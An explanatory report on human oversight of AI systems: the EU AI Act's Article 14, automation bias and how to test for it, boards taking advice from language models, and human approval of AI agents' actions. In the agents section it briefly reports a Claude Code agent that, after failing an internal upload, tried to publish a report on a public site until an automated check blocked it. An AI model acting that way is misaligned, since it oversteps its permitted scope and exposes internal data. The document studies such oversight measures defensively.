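Oversight under Article 14 aims to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and under misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. ISO/IEC 38507, by contrast, lets a governing body set the level of oversight according to its own risk appetite. A discriminatory scoring system violates people's rights even if the bank profits from it, whereas a bad loan only costs the bank money.

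The oversight measures must be in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The article gives no scale for this, though software that sends refusal letters by itself presumably needs more than software that shows "refuse" to an officer. It does list five abilities that the provider must make possible for the overseer:

| The overseer can | What this could mean for a loan officer |
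|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice malfunctions | Knowing that the model has seen few self-employed applicants |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Training, and practice with wrong recommendations |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knowing that 12% is a probability of default, and over what period |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Authority to approve a loan marked "refuse" |
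| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | A stop button that leaves applications waiting instead of refusing them |

The provider must enable these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the list doesn't require anyone to review every output. In some settings, a supervisor who monitors the stream of decisions and can stop it might be enough.

### Two people for one face

Article 14 requires case-by-case review for remote biometric identification, which identifies people from a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a watch list. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it.

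The word "separately" matters. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that the software wrongly matches 100 passers-by to a watch list, and an officer who checks the matches mistakenly confirms 20. A second officer with the same error rate would reduce the 20 to 4 if the two made their mistakes independently. If 10 of the 100 are lookalikes who would fool anybody, and only the first officer's other 10 mistakes are due to chance, about 11 would remain after both checks. If the second officer sees the first one's answer and agrees with it, all 20 would remain.

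EU or national law can waive the two-check rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if the rule is deemed disproportionate under that law. In these areas, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refused entry, and a single check may be weak. Research cited in Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* found that police in London judged the matches of a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the actual rate.

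### Provider and deployer

The provider can build an oversight measure into the system or specify one for the deployer to carry out. For the bank, the provider might build an override button and specify that a second officer recheck a sample of refusals. Under Article 26, the bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the instructions for use, ensure that its input data suit the system's purpose, and suspend the system if risks or malfunctions arise, as the German engineering association VDE explains.

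This division follows EU product safety law, which places most duties on the manufacturer. It works better for a stop button than for loan decisions, because the provider can make overriding a recommendation as easy as accepting it, but the bank decides whether a loan officer has forty seconds or twenty minutes per file.

### Systems that escape these duties

Article 6(3) exempts a stand-alone system on the Act's list if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. The exemption can apply to systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, flag decisions that depart from earlier patterns, or prepare material for an assessment. It never applies to systems that profile people, so the bank cannot use it for credit scores. Software that only sorts the documents in a loan file might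 qualify.

The provider makes this assessment before launch, and no authority reviews it in advance. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may rely too heavily even on a system meant only to support them. For example, software might compare a teacher's marks with their earlier ones and flag any that look unusual. The provider may intend the flags only to prompt a second look, but if the teacher changes every flagged mark without rereading the work, the software is influencing the marks. For such software, the exemption requires "proper human review", but the provider has to predict whether the school will carry it out. The CJEU, by contrast, judged SCHUFA's score by what happened to applicants with low scores.

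### The new dates

Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment published in July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems in products, according to a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). For AI in machinery, the Commission will instead write the requirements into the separate machinery rules.

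If a provider lawfully put at least one unit of an AI system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling that system without meeting the new duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. This gives providers a reason to leave old designs unchanged, including those that make a recommendation hard to override. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out.

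Late technical standards helped cause the delay. The Commission had proposed starting the duties only after it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available, with fixed deadlines after that. The European Parliament and the member states preferred fixed calendar dates. The duties will therefore begin in December 2027 even if the standard for human oversight is unfinished.

### What the draft standard covers

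If a provider follows a harmonised European standard, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The standard intended for Article 14 is prEN 18229-3, on human oversight. In October 2025 the European standards bodies adopted exceptional measures to finish their AI Act standards by the last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). These included a small drafting group for six of the most delayed texts. The human oversight draft came out only on 7 August 2026 and was open for comments until 7 October, according to the German standards body DIN's catalogue entry, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). No final version has appeared since, so this standard will probably miss the target.

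DIN sells the draft for 105.20 euros or more and publishes the contents list free of charge. The headings show which subjects the draft covers, though not what it requires. They divide oversight measures into three categories, which might look like this at the bank:

| Category in the draft | Possible example |
|---|---|
| Retrospective review | An auditor rechecks a sample of last month's refusals |
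| Alert-triggered intervention | Software warns a supervisor that refusals have doubled since noon |
| Continuous monitoring | A supervisor watches the decisions as they come in |

Human approval of each output before it takes effect has its own category only in a separate clause on remote biometric identification. That clause has headings on technically preventing unreviewed identifications and on keeping reviewers independent. Other headings cover the time available to react, overload, and cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible, as it would be for card-fraud software that blocks payments in milliseconds.

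The draft also has separate headings for the functions to disregard, override and reverse an output. In lending, an officer could disregard the recommendation by deciding from the file alone, override it by approving a loan marked "refuse", or reverse a refusal that has already gone out. Reversal isn't always possible, for example when a patient has already taken a drug. Two clauses, together less than a page long, deal with awareness of automation bias and tests for it.

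According to BSI, the document is mainly for organizations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. A bank that buys its scoring system may get more direct help from ISO/IEC 42105, the draft international guidance on human oversight, though following it would not create the same legal presumption.

### An insulin dose with a planted error

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), has published a non-binding guide to Article 14 with more concrete advice. One of its invented examples is a smart insulin pump for patients with a chronic disease:

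1. The system collects the patient's blood values and proposes the next dose.
2. A doctor validates the dose or adjusts it.
3. The patient fills the pump with that amount and administers it.
4. The system records both the proposed dose and the one the doctor chose.

For high-risk uses, AESIA usually recommends that a person validate each action. It is less favourable to automatic action that can be reversed later, because some harm to people's rights is hard to undo. This advice may not fit every device. A pump that adjusted its dose every few minutes, for example, could not wait for a doctor to validate each change.

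To counter automation bias, the guide suggests a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately makes wrong proposals. The provider builds the mode, and the deployer uses it to test and train staff before the system goes live. In one example, the system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor should notice, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose. In another, it proposes an amount of public aid that does not match a family's income and needs, and the official has to catch the error.

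Such a test would need 29 planted errors for a perfect score to be fairly good evidence that a doctor catches more than 90% of errors. A doctor who catches only 90% would still catch all 29 about 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). Showing the same for 99% would take 299 planted errors. The test should also include plenty of correct doses, because a doctor who rejected every dose would catch all the planted errors too.

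AESIA would allow forced errors only in test environments, since a planted error in live use could cause a real one. This precaution makes sense for insulin, but it limits what the test can show. If the live system errs in 1% of cases, it would take about 2,900 doses to produce 29 errors, so a practical test has to make errors more frequent. A doctor who finds an error in every fifth case will look harder than one who hasn't seen any for a month. A bank could get closer to working conditions by planting errors among live files and holding back the letters until someone had removed the errors.

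### Legislating against a bias

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It mentions only automation bias, and it requires the provider to make awareness of the bias possible, but doesn't directly require anyone to reduce it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a warning in the manual is still not enough if it changes nothing, because oversight has to be effective.

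Laux and Ruschemeier also find a mismatch between the duty and the causes of automation bias. Research links the bias to tiredness, workload, task complexity, training and accountability, as well as to screen design. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, while the deployer controls most of the rest. Article 26 does not mention automation bias, but they think the deployer's duty to supply competent and supported overseers can plausibly be read in light of Article 14. Under that reading, a bank would have to address the causes it controls, such as the number of files per officer.

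Proving a violation would be difficult. One wrong decision rarely shows bias, since careful officers also make mistakes. Re-creating the working conditions in an experiment afterwards would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists who examine the instructions, the working conditions and the time stamps on decisions. Such an expert could easily criticize Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds per claim, but a 90-second review of a simple file would be harder to judge.

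Measures against automation bias can also go too far and make decisions worse. Suppose a warning makes loan officers more suspicious, so that they correct 60% of the system's errors instead of 40% but wrongly override 10% of its correct outputs instead of 3%. If the system errs in 50 of 1,000 cases, the error rate is 5% without any review and 5.85% with review before the warning. After the warning, the officers leave 20 errors and introduce 95, for an error rate of 11.5%.

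The law does not mention the opposite fault, under-reliance, and Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that this may reflect a choice to tolerate human mistakes as long as people keep control. That preference is defensible, though the applicants whom officers wrongly refuse did not choose it. Laux and Ruschemeier want the harmonised standards to refer to current research on automation bias and on how people work with AI, so that the required measures can change with the evidence. Such standards should also cover under-reliance.

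### Green's objection

Green, who uses "human oversight" to mean only human review, doubts the premise behind rules of this kind. Of the 41 laws, proposals and policy documents on algorithms in government that Green collected, 20 restricted decisions made solely by automated means, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. The last group included the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act.

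The first of the argument's two steps is that people mostly cannot do what these rules expect, because they often misjudge when to depart from an algorithm. Explanations can even increase their trust in wrong outputs, and training reduces automation bias but does not remove it. Part of the difficulty is that an agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to check its predictions.

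Second, a safeguard that does not work can be worse than none, because it makes a flawed system look acceptable. In *Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and there is no reason to show judges a score that may not change any.

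Oversight rules can also shift blame onto the people who operate a system. After police in Detroit arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the technology companies also blamed the operators. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective could have investigated more carefully, but the department's leaders had chosen to use the system. Under ISO/IEC 38507, a voluntary standard, they could not pass on their accountability in this way.

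Green proposes that a government agency should have to justify an algorithm before using it. It would first ask whether the use is unacceptable however accurate the algorithm is. If not, the suitable role depends on how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used where research shows a benefit | Only people |
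| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used where research shows a benefit |

If people are to work with the algorithm, the agency would need experimental evidence that the combination improves decisions. It could begin with cheap experiments on laypeople, then test the staff who would use the system and plan how to monitor them once it is in use. It would then publish its case and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, under which city departments need the council's permission.

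### How far the objection reaches

One reply is that most of the rules in Green's survey are weaker than Article 14. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes a person who must take part in every decision from an overseer who can intervene without taking part in each one. Article 22 of the GDPR seems to call for the first and Article 14 for the second. Well-run oversight of the second kind may protect people better, because the law requires that the oversight work, not only that someone be present. But "effective", like "meaningful", has no set threshold, and *Constitutive vs. Corrective* acknowledges that setting one is hard when people don't agree on what is safe enough.

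*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls oversight effective if it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and describes three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. In a handover, people take over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, people find inadequate outputs and decide whether to override them. In synergy, people rely on the system exactly when they should, so that the combination can outperform either alone. Much of Green's evidence concerns error detection and synergy. A loan office that goes back to manual decisions when the credit bureau's data feed fails needs only a handover.

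Gaube and colleagues also want several layers of oversight. One person corrects individual outputs, a developer watches for declining accuracy over weeks, and a compliance officer enforces legal duties. Green's definition of human oversight covers only the first layer, but Green also proposes monitoring by the agency, so the two positions are closer than they look. Both treat it as a serious failure to give a person responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

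Another reply is that bad working conditions explain some of the poor results. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had better experiences when they looked for the system's typical weaknesses or focused on borderline grades. The workshops produced ideas for better screens and better jobs, but these still need to be tested to see whether they help overseers catch more errors.

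The Swedish radiologists and the Allegheny County staff also count against a general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, and Green acknowledges that the Allegheny staff resisted wrong scores. The behavior of most of the bail judges supports the claim. Because the results vary so much between settings, Green's demand for evidence looks stronger than the premise that oversight usually fails.

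The demand also has a drawback, because it places the burden of proof on the algorithm but not on the existing practice. Before Allegheny County's staff had the tool, they turned away many of the highest-risk calls, and nobody had to justify to a council how they chose which calls to investigate. Laboratory experiments would also have missed the fall in children's injuries that the Colorado trial suggests, because it appeared only in hospital records after the tool was in use. A limited randomized trial in live use would meet the demand for evidence without requiring the agency to know the answer beforehand.

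Evidence about how well oversight works cannot settle whether a system should be used at all. For example, testing the officers who check facial recognition matches cannot show whether police should use the technology. Green argues that effective oversight of an unjust system makes matters worse by giving the system a better defence. The AI Act handles such cases by banning certain uses. Green thought the list in the original proposal was minimal. The 2026 amendment added two bans, on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material.

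### Checklists or experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two extremes in how an authority could check whether a deployer's oversight works. At one extreme, an auditor uses a checklist to ask whether the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. This is cheap, but a bank that gives its overseers forty seconds per file could answer yes to all three questions.

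More detailed questions help somewhat. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists questions for hiring systems, including whether the screen shows several alternatives instead of a single prediction, whether more than one person oversees each case, and whether overseers' disagreements feed into later updates. An auditor can use the answers to spot obvious faults, but still can't tell from them how many errors anyone catches.

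At the other extreme is an experiment in which overseers work with the system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. Langer and colleagues warn that this takes expertise and money, that results may not carry over to another setting, and that nobody knows how often to repeat the test after software updates or staff changes. They suggest combining checklists and experiments, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results. But a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong, so the harm an error could do seems a better reason to run an experiment than an unclear result.

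The bank's experiment can be fairly small. Suppose ten officers each review 100 test files, 20 of them with planted errors. At 20 minutes per file, this takes 333 hours, or about one working week per officer. If they correct 40% of the 200 errors and spoil 3% of the 800 correct outputs, the margins of error are roughly 7 points and 1 point, and somewhat wider if officers differ a lot. The break-even error rate would then be between about 4% and 11%. The bank could conclude that review is worthwhile for a system that errs in 20% of cases but adds errors for one that errs in 2%. It would need a larger test for a system that errs in 7% of cases.

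Planted errors work only where the bank knows the right answer, but Article 14 also covers risks to rights, where there may be no agreed answer. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider treats selection as fair if each group's rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The system invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interviews, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's and fails the provider's test. Inviting one more woman would make the rates equal. An overseer could reasonably attribute so small a gap to chance, or look into it and find discrimination. The provider's 80% rule does not bind the overseer, who has to apply EU non-discrimination law, and that law relies more on context than on a fixed percentage.

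## Executives and boards who take advice from language models

A board that asks a language model whether to buy another company doesn't know the right answer, so it can't be tested with planted errors the way a bank's loan officers can. The bank's credit model answers one fixed question with a number, thousands of times a year, and the bank can check those numbers against later defaults. The board asks a new question each time and gets several pages of fluent text. The result of an acquisition may take five years to appear, and if the board declines, it never learns how the purchase would have turned out.

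Nobody knows the error rate of the advice that language models give executives and boards. Suppose a company makes two acquisitions a year on an AI system's advice and can eventually tell which were mistakes. To estimate the share of mistakes to within 10 percentage points, it would need almost 100 acquisitions, which would take about 48 years, and it would have replaced the model many times by then.

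Fluent writing also makes a model's advice harder to judge. A well-argued memo in favour of a deal is evidence for the deal only if the model would have been less favourable about a bad one. For illustration, suppose half of all proposals are good, and the model endorses 90% of the good ones and 80% of the bad ones. Its endorsement raises the chance that a deal is good from 50% to only 53%. An endorsement from a colleague who endorses 70% of good deals and 30% of bad ones raises it to 70%, even if the colleague writes badly.

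A board can partly test this without waiting for outcomes. Staff could submit the same file in two separate conversations, once with a serious flaw added, such as a large lawsuit against the target. If both memos recommend the purchase with equal confidence, the board should give the recommendation little weight. The test covers only the flaws that staff think to add.

Directors are already using AI without waiting for such tests. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) describes boards that use it to summarize papers, rehearse meetings and challenge management, often without a formal policy. *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* (Jørgensen, 2026) reports that nearly half of public companies have not yet formally allowed AI in board work.

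### Forecasting Nvidia's share price

In the best-known experiment on executives, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders showed more than 300 managers and executives a recent chart of the share price of Nvidia, the AI chipmaker, which had risen steeply. Each participant privately forecast the price one month ahead. Some then consulted ChatGPT and others talked to colleagues, and all gave a new forecast.

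In Çelebi's *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (2025), executives who consulted ChatGPT raised their stock forecasts by an average of $5.11, while those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by $2.20. The ChatGPT group was also more overconfident and made less accurate forecasts.

The evidence that ChatGPT made executives more optimistic is stronger than the evidence that it made them less accurate. Each participant's change of forecast is a separate observation, but everyone who forecast the same month shares one outcome. For example, raising a forecast from $140 to $145.11 improves it if the price ends above about $142.56 and worsens it if the price ends below. In a month when Nvidia jumped, the same advice would have made forecasts more accurate. Results from a single stock therefore can't show that ChatGPT makes executives worse forecasters in general, and the version they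 used is now old.

The optimism has a plausible explanation, though. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that language models extend past trends too far when they forecast returns, although the returns of individual stocks tend to reverse. Their forecasts were too optimistic on average, and their ranges of likely outcomes were too narrow. This tendency to extend trends would push up forecasts based on a chart of Nvidia after a long rise.

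Executives forecast badly without AI too. The 2024 version of the same paper cites surveys in which executives gave ranges that should have contained the market's return 80% of the time but did so only 36% of the time. ChatGPT's ranges were much less overconfident. *Can ChatGPT reduce human financial analysts’ optimistic biases?* found that ChatGPT's forecasts of Chinese companies' results could correct professional analysts' optimism. Whether a model adds or removes optimism seems to depend on the task and on whom it advises.

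### Simulated boards and agreeable chatbots

Researchers at the business schools INSEAD and Wharton gave the same agenda to six boards of human executives and one board of AI chatbots, as Stern describes in *Aye, robot*. Evaluators scored the boards on eight criteria. The AI board did significantly better on decision quality, use of evidence, members' participation and planning of next steps, according to *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* The human boards lost focus, repeated discussions and overlooked data. The AI board was weaker at building trust and showing empathy.

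The evaluators judged a discussion of one business case, not what later happened to a company. Some of the criteria also favor software, because chatbots don't get tired or defer to the chair. Still, overlooking data in the file is a real fault, and a board could use AI to correct it without giving AI a say in the decision. The researchers recommend using AI boards to rehearse discussions and find blind spots.

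In an earlier simulation, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, ran a virtual car company against students and managers. *AI as boss*, from heise online, describes the result as mixed because the model beat the best human players on key figures but handled market shocks badly. Current models might do better, but shocks are the part of an executive's job for which past data give the least guidance.

Another worry is that a chatbot will agree with whatever the executive already thinks. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested this over 30 decision tasks. The researchers found no evidence that participants who leaned opposite ways grew more confident in opposite directions, as would be expected if chatbots simply reinforced people's leanings. Participants' guesses about what other people would choose did move closer together.

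That is reassuring about flattery, but it points to a different problem for boards. Seven directors who each consult the same model may form similar opinions and take their agreement for confirmation, as the radiologists did when AI repeated what they had already seen. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Forward-Thinking Boards Are Using AI* suggests that directors start by all using the same model for a few meetings. This makes it easier to learn together, but also easier to mistake one model's advice for seven independent opinions.

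### An observer in Abu Dhabi and a voting member in Kazakhstan

The Abu Dhabi investment company IHC made an AI system called Aiden Insight an observer on its board. Aiden analyses data, assesses risks, monitors compliance and presents its findings during board meetings, but only the human directors vote and are accountable for those votes. IHC says that a later version answers directors' questions and makes recommendations, for example on how to limit rising tax and finance costs. *A New Governance Paradigm is Necessary for AI-Powered Boards* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) points out that Aiden has no fiduciary duty, the legal duty of directors to act with care and loyalty.

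*First in the Region* (2025), from Kazakhstan's national wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, presents an AI system called SKAI as an independent member of the fund's board "with voting rights". SKAI analyses regulations, internal documents and the board's decisions since 2008. It first took part in a board meeting in October 2025, chaired by the prime minister, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025).

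Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists SKAI as one of the fund's eight board members. The four independent directors are all people. According to a draft listing document on HKEXnews for a railway company that the fund owns, the government, as the fund's sole shareholder, appointed SKAI as an additional member "on a pilot basis".

None of these documents explains how the fund counts SKAI's vote. If each member has one vote and a simple majority decides, SKAI can change the result only when the seven people split 4–3. If four people support a proposal, SKAI can block it by voting against it and creating a tie. It can't carry a proposal that four people oppose unless the chairman is one of the three supporters and has a casting vote.

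The rules for directors also fit SKAI poorly. A Samruk-Kazyna director with a conflict of interest must declare it and abstain. SKAI runs on a supercomputer owned by Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's companies. It is unclear whether that would count as a conflict when the board discusses Kazakhtelecom, or who would declare it.

### When Delaware protects reliance on advice

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the law encourages directors to take advice. Under section 141(e) of the state's General Corporation Law, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on information from the company's officers, employees and board committees. The same protection applies when they rely on anyone else the company selected with reasonable care, if they reasonably believe the matter is within that person's expert competence.

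A board that buys a company on the advice of a carefully chosen investment bank can defend itself if the advice proves wrong. It loses that defence if it knew the bank had misunderstood the business. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) summarizes the law as protecting good-faith reliance on competent experts but not blind reliance. The limits of this protection are disputed even for human advisers. *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law* (Uebler, 2010) argues that it should also cover directors who have a personal interest in the deal.

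Whether an AI system can be such an adviser is disputed. A commentary on Mondaq argues that it can't, because it is not a "person" who exercises professional judgement or takes legal responsibility. On this view, directors would have to rely instead on the people who use the system and check its output. The board may rely on an AI analysis that a finance director has verified and presented, for example, but a director who pastes the board papers into a chatbot at home is not protected when relying on its answer.

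One reply is that the company that supplies the AI system is a legal person, and CLS Blue Sky Blog discusses reliance on vendors under section 141(e). That reply works better for a specialist tool that a company has chosen and tested for one purpose than for a general chatbot, whose supplier has not seen the board's question and doesn't present itself as an expert on the deal. The legal scholar Zhaoyi Li, whose work Heminway (2026) reviews in *Bots as Corporate Directors?*, goes further and suggests that an AI agent could serve effectively in a decision-making role like a human director's. If that is true, refusing to treat its advice as expert would look odd, but this is more an argument for changing the law than for reading section 141(e) differently.

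The dispute matters less than it may seem, because directors without section 141(e) still have the business judgment rule. Under that rule, courts generally don't second-guess decisions that directors made in good faith and with reasonable care to inform themselves. AI advice can help directors inform themselves, but using it doesn't prove on its own that they took care. Jørgensen adds that AI may raise expectations of what a diligent board should find out, so ignoring it could also become hard to defend.

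Courts have not settled how far boards must supervise AI itself. As of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided a claim that a board failed to oversee AI risk (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026, *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*).

### The warning and the plan

A Delaware contract case from March 2026 shows how an executive can go wrong with partly sound advice. The South Korean games company Krafton had bought the studio Unknown Worlds for $500 million, plus up to $250 million if sales were high enough. The contract left the studio's leaders in operational control, and Krafton could dismiss them only for cause. In spring 2025, Krafton forecast that a new game would probably trigger a payment of about $192 million.

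Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, wanted to avoid paying. On 2 June, the head of corporate development warned Kim that dismissing the leaders would not remove the obligation and could lead to a lawsuit. Kim asked ChatGPT, which also answered that the payment would be difficult to cancel. When Kim asked how to proceed if the two sides reached no deal, ChatGPT produced a strategy that included locking the studio out of its publishing platform and preparing a legal defence. Krafton followed most of it and dismissed the leaders on 1 July.

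In *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc.*, the judge, Will (2026), found that Krafton had breached the contract. The court reinstated the studio's chief executive, extended the period for earning the extra payment, and left any damages for a later phase. Will did not interpret section 141(e) in the ruling.

ChatGPT's first answer agreed with the human adviser's warning, so it is not clear that a more accurate model would have helped. The question then changed from whether Krafton could avoid the payment to how it could put pressure on the studio. A director who saw only the resulting strategy might never have learned about either warning.

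The strategy also called for Krafton to log all communications. Kim admitted at trial to deleting relevant ChatGPT logs, but the court could still reconstruct much of the advice from messages Kim had sent to colleagues. Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* warns that executives' prompts can become evidence and may not be protected by the confidentiality that covers legal advice.

### What a board should record about an acquisition

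Suppose a Delaware company that lends online considers buying a smaller rival for $40 million. (The company and its figures are invented.) The rival earns $4 million a year. A language model's memo predicts another $2 million a year in cost savings and recommends the purchase. If the company wants a return of 12% a year and profits stay level, the rival is worth

(4 + 2) / 0.12 = $50 million

The recommendation depends on the savings, because without them the rival is worth only $33.3 million. The purchase breaks even at savings of $0.8 million a year. The memo's length and polish are not evidence that the company will save that much, so the finance director checks the supplier contracts. They support savings of $1.5 million, which lowers the value to $45.8 million. The finance director also reads the rival's largest contract, which the memo didn't mention. It is with a retailer that brings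 in $1 million of the profit and may leave if the rival changes owner. If the retailer leaves, the value falls to $37.5 million, and the company would be overpaying.

One director still objects, arguing that most of the savings would come from dismissing the staff who collect overdue loans, so only $0.5 million is realistic. The director says the rival would then be worth $37.5 million even if the retailer stayed. The others see from the finance director's list that the $1.5 million comes from duplicate software contracts. They approve the purchase on condition that the retailer first agrees in writing to stay.

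The minutes could record all this in a page:

| | An entry of little use | An entry that someone can check later |
|---|---|---|
| Question put | "Management consulted AI" | Every prompt in order, the model's version, and the files it received |
| Evidence checked | "Management reviewed the analysis" | The finance director compared profits with audited accounts, cut the savings to $1.5 million and found the retailer's right to leave |
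| Dissent heard | "The board held a full discussion" | One director expected savings of $0.5 million and a value of $37.5 million, and voted against |
| Reasons given | "The board accepted the recommendation" | The savings come from software contracts, and the purchase depends on the retailer's agreement |

The prompts matter because they show whether anyone asked for the case against the deal. Recording them in order would have exposed the shift in Kim's questions. The checks also matter for section 141(e), because directors can rely on an officer's report more safely than on a chatbot's. To preserve dissent, directors could write down their own estimates of the savings before reading the memo.

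A record like this also gives the company feedback sooner. Nobody will know for years whether the purchase was wise, but within 18 months the company can compare the actual savings with the recorded figures of $2 million, $1.5 million and $0.5 million. Over several deals, it would learn whether the model's savings forecasts tend to be too high, though it still wouldn't know how often the model's recommendations are wrong.

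The board remains accountable for the purchase whoever or whatever advised it, as ISO/IEC 38507 makes clear. But it can't prepare every item this thoroughly. Samruk-Kazyna's board dealt with 79 matters in 21 meetings in 2025, or almost four per meeting. A full record makes most sense for large decisions that are hard to reverse. For a summary of routine papers, having one director compare a few passages with the originals may be enough.

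## AI agents that ask a person to approve their actions

A language model's advice to buy a company has no effect until the board acts on it, but an AI agent can act by itself. It works towards a goal over many steps, which may include sending an email, changing a database or paying an invoice. It can therefore go from presenting options to executing them, the boundary that ISO/IEC 38507 tells governing bodies to watch. The usual safeguard is for a person to approve the agent's actions beforehand.

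*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes access control, which determines which data a system can reach, from action control, which determines what the system may do at the moment it acts. A bank that lets an agent read customer files still has to decide whether the agent may change them.

### One step out of fifty

Unlike a loan officer, who sees the whole application, someone who approves an agent's actions often sees a single step, which can look harmless out of context. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the programming agent Claude Code, describes a case among its own staff in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check blocked this, but a busy person asked to approve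 "upload report" might have agreed.

An agent's errors also carry over from one step to the next. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives the example of an agent that invents an inventory figure and then orders far too much or too little. The order is consistent with the invented figure, so a person who checks only the order finds nothing wrong.

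Approving every step is also a weak defence when there are many steps. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of a serious error. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. The reviewer from the first section, who corrects 40% of errors, would lower this to about 26%, but would have to review all 50 steps and would wrongly stop one or two correct ones in every run.

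### Limits before approvals

Singapore's government launched the framework at Davos in January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026, a ministry press release). The latest version, 1.5, is dated 20 May and was updated on 5 June. The framework is voluntary, but organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*). In October the government released a starter kit for testing agents (Chee, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*, 2026) and said it was reviewing its frameworks as agents become more autonomous (CNA, *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly*, 2026). In November a minister told Parliament that work on safeguards and standards was continuing (AsiaOne,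 *'Who answers for AI agents?'*, 2026), so more guidance may follow.

IMDA recommends first limiting what the agent can do, since nobody has to review an action the agent can't take. An agent should have only the tools and data its task requires, and no more authority than the person it acts for. It should also have its own identity in the organization's systems, tied to a person or department. IMDA prefers limits built into the software to written instructions. If an agent must not delete records, the organization should withhold the delete function instead of telling the agent not to use it.

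One of the framework's case studies is a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources chooses which records the agent may use and sets a ceiling on the total transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware blocks anything outside these limits. The ceiling limits the total loss, but it wouldn't reveal that two employees had received each other's pay.

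Within the limits, IMDA describes four levels of human involvement:

| Level | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Approves every action |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps, such as any payment, and can take over at any time |
| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount |
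| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing in advance, but may audit the actions afterwards |

### Which steps need approval

IMDA recommends requiring human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can also add their own checkpoints.

Whether an action can be reversed determines when a person can review it. If an agent books a meeting for the wrong day, someone can notice later and move it. A person has to check an email to a customer before it goes out. A signed contract can sometimes be cancelled, but that depends on the other party and may cost money.

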